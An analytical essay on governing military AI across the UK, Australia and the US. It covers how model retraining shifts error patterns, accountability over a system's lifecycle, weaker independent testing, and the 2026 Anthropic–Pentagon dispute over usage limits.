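The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the senior officers' first statements. Its tone is confident, but it describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". In all the statements, the most significant challenge is a shortage of qualified and experienced staff. Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Organisations also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms and found that suppliers varied in ability.

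Some organisations were not yet experienced enough to be what officials call "intelligent customers", able to tell a good product from a bad one. The ministry warns that this can duplicate work, frustrate suppliers and leave users unwilling to adopt the tools. This inexperience matters more because the British system relies on each organisation to judge its own risks. The report is useful because the ministry admits weaknesses in its own system. But the ministry does not say how many projects received each risk rating, how many failed an assessment or whether anyone has used the duty to stop, so readers cannot tell whether the checks have changed a decision.

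### When an update changes the errors

A model can pass its acceptance test and later become less suitable, even if nobody changes it, because the enemy, the terrain or the data changes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system which tested well can fail six months into operational use. Retraining is the usual remedy, but operators who have learned when to doubt the old model may misjudge the new one.

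Suppose, with invented figures, that the targeting tool labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. Eighty of the errors occur at dusk, when analysts check carefully and catch 95% of them. They catch only 70% of the errors in daylight, because the tool is usually right then. The table shows what happens if the developers replace the model but the analysts keep checking in the same way.

| Model | Errors at dusk | Errors in daylight | Accuracy | Errors that analysts miss |
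|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 90% | 10 |
| Retrained | 20 | 80 | 90% | 25 |
| Retrained and more accurate | 20 | 40 | 94% | 13 |

The original model just meets the requirement, since analysts catch 90 of its 100 errors. The retrained model has the same accuracy, but analysts catch only 75 of its errors. They miss more errors even with the more accurate model than with the original, because more of them occur where analysts have learned to check less carefully.

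*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, provides some experimental support for this. It found that an update that made software more accurate could worsen people's decisions with it if the update introduced errors they did not expect. The paper proposes measuring compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, if the original and the first retrained model share 20 errors, the retrained model gets 820 of the original's 900 correct labels right, a compatibility of 91%. Developers can also penalise new errors during retraining, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. The experiment used a simple task and online workers, so it does not show how large the effect would be among trained analysts.

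JSP 936 rightly requires tests of both old and new behaviour after retraining, but a team that compared only the two versions' averages would miss a change in which cases the system gets wrong. The team should compare errors case by case, tell the analysts where the errors have moved, and let them practise with the new version before it goes live.

Retesting after frequent updates takes a lot of analysts' time. The larger trial in the earlier example took 40 analyst-days. If the supplier updated the tool every two weeks, repeating the trial each time would take 1,040 analyst-days a year, more than four full-time analysts could work. A force could run automatic comparisons on every update and hold trials with people only when an update changes the pattern of errors. It could also accept fewer updates, except for urgent security fixes.

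The law also leaves unclear which updates need a legal review. Many states must review the legality of a "new" weapon, but Goussac and Boulanin point out that the treaty requiring this does not define "new". Retraining that changes what a drone attacks might create a new weapon, but a small correction to a map display would hardly do so. A contract could help by requiring the supplier to report any change that affects targeting and to provide the documents that lawyers need.

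### New uses and withdrawal

A tool can also become dangerous when it is put to a new use, even if the software stays the same. Suppose an army buys software to find its broken-down lorries from the air, and staff later use it to nominate enemy lorries for attack. A false alarm that would once have wasted a journey may now kill a driver. When a system's use changes, JSP 936 requires the ministry to re-examine how people control it and who is responsible. The person who owns the risk must also have enough information to understand it before anyone reuses a model.

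The weak point is that somebody has to recognise the new use. An officer can start using a recommendation tool differently in an afternoon, without the contract that buying a weapon requires. The force could restrict who may send the tool's output to targeting staff, and treat any request to lift the restriction as a change of purpose.

Retirement gets less attention. The British directive's lifecycle chapter has headings from planning to modification but none for withdrawal, although it lists obsolescence among the things to plan for. After a system is withdrawn, investigators may need the exact version that recommended a strike years earlier. Copies of the software or its watch-lists may remain in other systems, where people still trust them. Analysts also need time to relearn the task without the tool, particularly if no replacement is ready.

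### Australia and the United States

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) requires an identifiable official to be accountable for the AI at every stage from research to decommissioning. Before handing it over, that official must document and accept its risks and limitations and explain them to the next official. This should ensure that operators learn about weaknesses the buyers knew of. The safeguards are weaker for an update made between handovers, because the general duty to maintain controls still applies but no new official has to read the documented risks and limitations.

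*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), issued by the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department), took effect on 8 September. It tells the department's organisations to adopt human-centred design and regularly involve representative users, for example through interviews, workshops and usability tests. Programmes on the main software purchasing route must also make agreements that commit users to taking part throughout development, while other programmes are encouraged to do so.

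These rules don't apply to software funded as research or early prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, the developers may already have decided how to divide the work between people and software. The department also wants programmes to measure user satisfaction and how much people use a product. These measures are sensible for a payroll system, but for targeting software, an analyst who approves every target within seconds might score well on both.

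| | UK | Australia | US software rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory steps | Risk rating, tests after retraining, stopping a system that misbehaves | Legal compliance, an accountable official, documented handovers, controls that match the risk | User involvement, continuous testing, performance checks before and during use |
| Who checks | Senior officers within each organisation, with the riskiest projects going higher | The accountable official, the Defence AI Centre, and outside auditors and parliamentary committees | The organisation concerned, with the operational test office overseeing designated programmes |
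| Must users be involved? | Yes, in design and testing, including after retraining | They must receive training and support, but the policy states no duty to involve them in design | Yes, regularly, though not in early research |

The American instruction treats testing as "continuous activities, not final gates". This suits software that changes every few weeks, and the rules still require formal evidence for decisions to field it. But without a clear gate, a product already in use may be harder to refuse. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that organisations must monitor AI against performance benchmarks while it operates. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to code that is critical for safety or security.

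Independent testers could hold back systems that fail the requirements, and the US Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But in 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office behind the manual to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. He said the review behind the cuts had found redundant work that slowed deployment. An office of 46 people cannot closely examine every update across the armed forces, so much of the checking will fall to the organisations that want the software.

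The arrangements for drones concentrate authority further. A memo of 29 June 2026, which MeriTalk reported, created a single manager for unmanned and autonomous systems. The US Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts this manager in charge of developing, buying, fielding and sustaining them, on the grounds that the department must move "at the speed this moment demands". One manager can make sure that training is updated when the software changes, and cannot easily blame another office if it isn't. But the same person is under pressure to deliver quickly, so testers who report to somebody else become more important.

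### Who sets the limits on a commercial model?

A military that buys a commercial model may be unable to change the supplier's design choices. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who should control some of those choices. Anthropic supplied its Claude models on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, the defence secretary told the Pentagon to demand that suppliers allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors.

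Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet address what AI could reveal about people from data the government can lawfully obtain. The department replied that it had no interest in unlawful mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. It held that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that a private company should not be able to veto a military operation.

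The two limits raise different issues. The ban on using an unreliable model in a weapon is a technical limit, like a manufacturer's maximum load for a crane, and trials could eventually show that the ban is no longer needed. "Any lawful use" does not address reliability, because a use can be lawful and still be beyond what the model does well. The limit on surveillance depends more on a political judgement about privacy. The department has the stronger claim to make such judgements on behalf of voters, but voters cannot easily assess surveillance they do not know about.

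In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither ruling required the department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits, and the department could turn to suppliers with fewer restrictions. Without a contractual limit, the main American constraints on autonomous weapons are the law of war and Directive 3000.09, which the department can revise.

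A supplier can restrict how a model is used through the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. A contractual limit is hard to enforce on a secret network, where the supplier may not see how people use the model. A trained refusal works without supplier monitoring, but an officer may discover it only in the middle of an operation, and a later update may change it. Operators need to know what the model will refuse before they rely on it. Hogan Lovells uses a fictional case to warn that ordinary commercial terms may be inadequate when supplier limits, fast procurement and operational need conflict.

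Buyer and supplier could settle much of this before signing. The contract could list the excluded uses and require the supplier to give notice of every update and keep the old version available until operators have tested the new one. Operators could also try the model on realistic tasks to find out what it refuses to do. The two sides would still have to agree on who decides if they disagree during an operation, and on how quickly the supplier may withdraw a model that people's safety depends on.
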